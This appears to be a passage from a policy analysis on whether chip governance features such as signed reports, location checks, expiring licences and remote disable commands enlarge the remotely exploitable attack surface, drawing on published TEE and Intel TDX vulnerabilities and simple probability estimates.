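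| Tenant or ordinary program | Cross-GPU timing channel, PAGE404 | Length of another customer's texts | Separate memory controllers or GPUs |
| Tenant or ordinary program | CVE-2024-0141 | Loss of service | HGX software update |
| BMC administrator | CVE-2024-0114 | Control of the HMC | HGX software update |
| Host control | Foreshadow, SGAxe, LVI, ÆPIC Leak, Plundervolt | Enclave secrets, including some attestation keys | Microcode, new keys; for LVI, recompiled programs |
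| Host control | CacheWarp, StackWarp, Skyfall | Keys, register contents, logins without a password | Microcode |
| Host control | SEVered | A VM's whole memory | SEV-SNP |
| Host control | CIPHERLEAKS, Heracles | Keys and passwords | Ciphertext hiding on newer AMD chips |
| Host control | Heckler, WeSee | Logins without a password; kernel memory | Linux updates, incomplete on AMD |
| Host control | CounterSEVeillance, TDXdown, TDXploit | Secrets inferred from how a program runs | Careful programming; updates to the TDX module |
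| Host control | RMPocalypse, BreakFAST, Staleus | A VM's memory; forged information about it | Changes to AMD's firmware |
| Host control | EntrySign | Altered microcode | Microcode and SEV firmware updates |
| Host control and boot firmware | Fabricked, Mior | A VM's memory; forged reports | AMD firmware updates |
| Host control and boot firmware | MilanLaunchy with BadFuse | The seed behind a chip's attestation keys | None on Milan |
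| Physical access and host control | WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail, DDRop | Keys, protected memory or forged reports | No complete fix; control of who can touch the server |

Only the two BMC flaws in the table are remotely exploitable in the strict sense. That doesn't mean such flaws are rare, because TEE researchers assume a hostile host and so mostly publish attacks that use one. But the long list of broken TEEs is poor evidence for a claim about remote exploitation, because an attacker would usually need another flaw first to get onto the machine.

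The BMC entries support the objection best, because a remote disable command, like a BMC, would have to be remotely reachable at all times.

### Outsiders who abuse a feature and owners who evade it

An outsider might want to shut down a competitor's chips or use a governance feature to break into the competitor's servers. An owner who has smuggled a chip instead wants the feature to report that everything is in order. Because the owner already has the chip and controls its host, evasion reduces the feature's value but doesn't enlarge the remotely exploitable attack surface.

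Most of the attacks in the table would be more useful to the owner than to a remote attacker. For instance, an owner could use a stolen attestation key to forge a chip's reports. A host can also stop an agent or disconnect the server. Officials then have to decide how to treat a server that stops reporting, since they can't tell whether it was smuggled or is broken.

Measures against evasion can increase the risk of abuse. An owner can easily stop a software agent, but NVIDIA can replace it the same day if somebody finds a flaw. If designers move the check into the chip's firmware or fuses, the owner can no longer simply uninstall it, but a flaw becomes harder to fix and could affect every chip of that generation. AMD's Milan chips had such a flaw. Reber's point about permanence therefore applies most strongly to the designs that are hardest to evade.

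### What live migration added to Intel TDX

Intel's expansion of TDX since its first release is a test of how new functions affect a security-critical component. Like governance features, the additions give someone outside the VM new commands. Version 1.5 of the TDX module, the trusted software between host and VM, introduced live migration and partitioning, which lets a confidential VM run other VMs inside it. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) count 34,862 added lines of code, about 8,000 of which are definitions and tables.

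Live migration moves a running VM to another server, so that a cloud company can repair or update the first one. With an ordinary VM, the two hosts simply copy the memory across. A TDX host must not see that memory, so the process needs more steps:

1. A helper VM on each server checks that the other server is genuine and acceptable under the migration policy.
2. The helpers exchange encryption keys generated by the TDX modules.
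3. The source module encrypts the VM's memory piece by piece, and the untrusted hosts carry the pieces across while the VM keeps running.
4. The source stops the VM and sends its registers, its settings and any memory that has changed in the meantime.
5. The VM continues on the destination, and only one copy may ever run.

The module can now build a VM from scratch or import one from encrypted pieces. Importing takes so long that the module may pause partway to let the host handle interrupts. When it resumes, it has to make sure that nothing changed during the pause.

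Google's team found one flaw that let a host take over a VM completely and four that could leak the module's own confidential memory. According to *Intel*, a report on the review in the trade magazine CRN, the most serious flaw let a host change a VM from "migratable" to "debug" during a migration. The host could then read everything in the VM. A migration can happen at any time, according to SecurityWeek, so the host could wait until the VM had passed attestation and received its secrets. In the insurer's case, the cloud company could have read the decrypted model, the same result as with Fabricked.

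Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no sign that anyone had exploited them against its customers. According to CRN, the team also reported 35 less critical weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. The team used Google's Gemini language model to help analyse the code, while two conventional code-analysis tools found little.

This is good evidence that a new function can break an existing protection. It can't be used to estimate a rate of flaws per line, because the reviewers looked hardest at the new code. Google Project Zero (2023) had also confirmed 10 vulnerabilities in the first version's source code before release. More important for the objection, the reviewers assumed a malicious host or VM. Someone with only network access could not send the module the commands that triggered the migration flaw.

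### Features that close interfaces

NVIDIA's GPU-CC mode adds code for keys, encrypted channels and attestation, but the scan by Gu and colleagues indicated that its firewall also hides nearly all of the GPU's registers from the host. An attacker who controls the host can therefore read less of the GPU's interface than with the mode off.

GPU-CC is a security feature, and whether a governance feature could have the same effect depends on its design. For example, requiring chips to run only signed firmware would remove a way to install malicious firmware but add a signature check that could be flawed. The scan also measured what a host can read, not what a network attacker can reach.

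Not every governance feature enlarges the remotely exploitable attack surface. For example, an inspector could visit a data centre, connect a laptop to a server and request the signed report that the GPU can already produce. This inspection needs no new code on the chip and no network connection. We can infer little from this example about features that do need a network connection.

### Ten interfaces and an eleventh

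The objection is right that adding an interface an outsider can reach can raise the chance of an exploitable flaw. Suppose a server has ten such interfaces, each with an independent 5% chance of having one. The chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%. An eleventh interface raises this to 1 − 0.95¹¹ = 43.1%.

The increase is three percentage points if outsiders can reach the new interface, it is as safe as the others, its flaws are independent of theirs, and nothing else changes.

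| Change in the assumptions | Chance of at least one remotely exploitable flaw |
|---|---|
| An eleventh interface like the others | 43.1% |
| Only someone who controls the host can reach it | 40.1% |
| It uses exactly the same code as an existing interface and fails only when that one does | 40.1% |
| It is new, complicated code with a 30% chance of a flaw | 58.1% |
| It lets the operator close two of the old interfaces | 37.0% |

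The claim depends most on the assumption that remote attackers can reach the feature, because a feature they can't reach doesn't change the remote risk. The other rows show why "every" is too strong even for features on the network, although a new interface that replaces nothing will normally add some risk.

The calculation also treats all flaws as equally bad. Suppose a management interface has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that would let an attacker stop one server with eight GPUs. The expected loss is 0.4 GPUs. A disable command for 100,000 GPUs might have only a 1% chance of a flaw, but the expected loss would be 1,000 GPUs. A feature can therefore add very little to the chance of an attack and still add most of the expected damage. This is the strongest part of Reber's argument, but it concerns the consequences of an attack more than the size of the attack surface.

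### Four features compared

The four designs below are simplified, and a real product could combine several of them.

| Feature | New code | Reach | Worst outcome from an outsider's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed report on request | Very little on chips that already have attestation | Software on the server, or an inspector on site | Leaked details of the chip and its firmware |
| Location check | A program that answers challenges quickly; servers at known places | Those servers, over the network | A break-in through the program; a list of where many chips are |
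| Expiring licence | A clock or counter, a signature check and a limit on the chip's work | Whoever delivers the licence, possibly by hand | Chips stop because renewals fail |
| Remote disable command | A receiver that is always available, a signature check and an off switch | The network, at any time | Every chip that accepts the same key stops at once |

A signed report adds the least attack surface because the chip only returns information. If the signing key leaks, as in TEE.fail, verifiers can no longer trust the reports, but the attacker still can't send the chip commands.

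A common proposal for location checks builds on the same signature. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A "landmark server" at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. The round-trip time sets a maximum distance between them. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 400 kilometres away by cable. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip could be in southern Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and would need a round trip of at least 26 milliseconds.

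An owner can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it appear nearer by speeding up the signal. The location test loses accuracy if the chip is slow to sign, because each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. It also assumes that only the chip has its signing key. According to Transformer, researchers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips. The method adds attack surface mostly in the software that passes messages between the network and the GPU. NVIDIA or a government agency would also have to protect the collected locations.

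A chip with an expiring licence doesn't need a permanent connection. Suppose a licence lasts 30 days and the operator renews it after 20. If an attacker blocks the issuer's renewal service for nine days, no chips stop. If the attacker blocks it for eleven days, chips begin to stop, even though the attacker has not found a flaw in any of them. A longer licence gives honest operators more time to respond, but it also lets a smuggled chip run for longer.

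A remote disable command has the worst outcome if exploited and the widest reach. An attacker needs either the signing key or a flaw in the signature check, and EntrySign showed that such a check can be faulty across five generations of processor cores. Smugglers can evade the command by keeping their chips off the network, so honest owners, whose chips stay connected, would carry most of the risk. The objection that governance features enlarge the attack surface is strongest against this feature, but the Chip Security Act, as described in December 2026, would not require it.

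### Mitigations and their limits

The most direct mitigation is to accept no incoming connections. The agent or chip contacts a fixed server at regular intervals, so an outsider who scans the network finds nothing to connect to. But the agent still has to process the server's replies, so someone who takes over that server may be able to exploit a flaw in thousands of agents.

Designers can also limit what a feature can do. NVIDIA's read-only Fleet Intelligence agent is safer in normal use than one that can reconfigure a GPU. However, "read-only" describes the agent's intended behavior, and a compromised agent may do anything its privileges allow. Administrators install the agent with root privileges, so operators should check which privileges it keeps while running and which machines can reach its HTTP interface.

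If a feature can stop chips, giving groups of chips different keys limits the damage from a stolen key. With 100,000 chips divided into 100 equal groups, one stolen key can stop 1,000 chips instead of all of them. Requiring signatures from two organisations also reduces the risk. If each has a 2% chance of having its key stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of both keys being stolen that year is 0.04%. Neither measure helps if the signature check itself is flawed, because all the chips run the same code.

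Independent review finds flaws before attackers do, but one review is not enough. Intel reports that it spent four months with Microsoft reviewing TDX 1.5, focusing partly on live migration. They examined 29 possible lines of attack and found several vulnerabilities. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* describes five months of work with Google in 2025 that uncovered the migration flaw. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) announced further flaws in TDX firmware that could let a privileged host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Google had already updated its own servers. If a law requires a governance feature, operators can't switch it off while they wait for such an update unless the rules allow them to suspend it.
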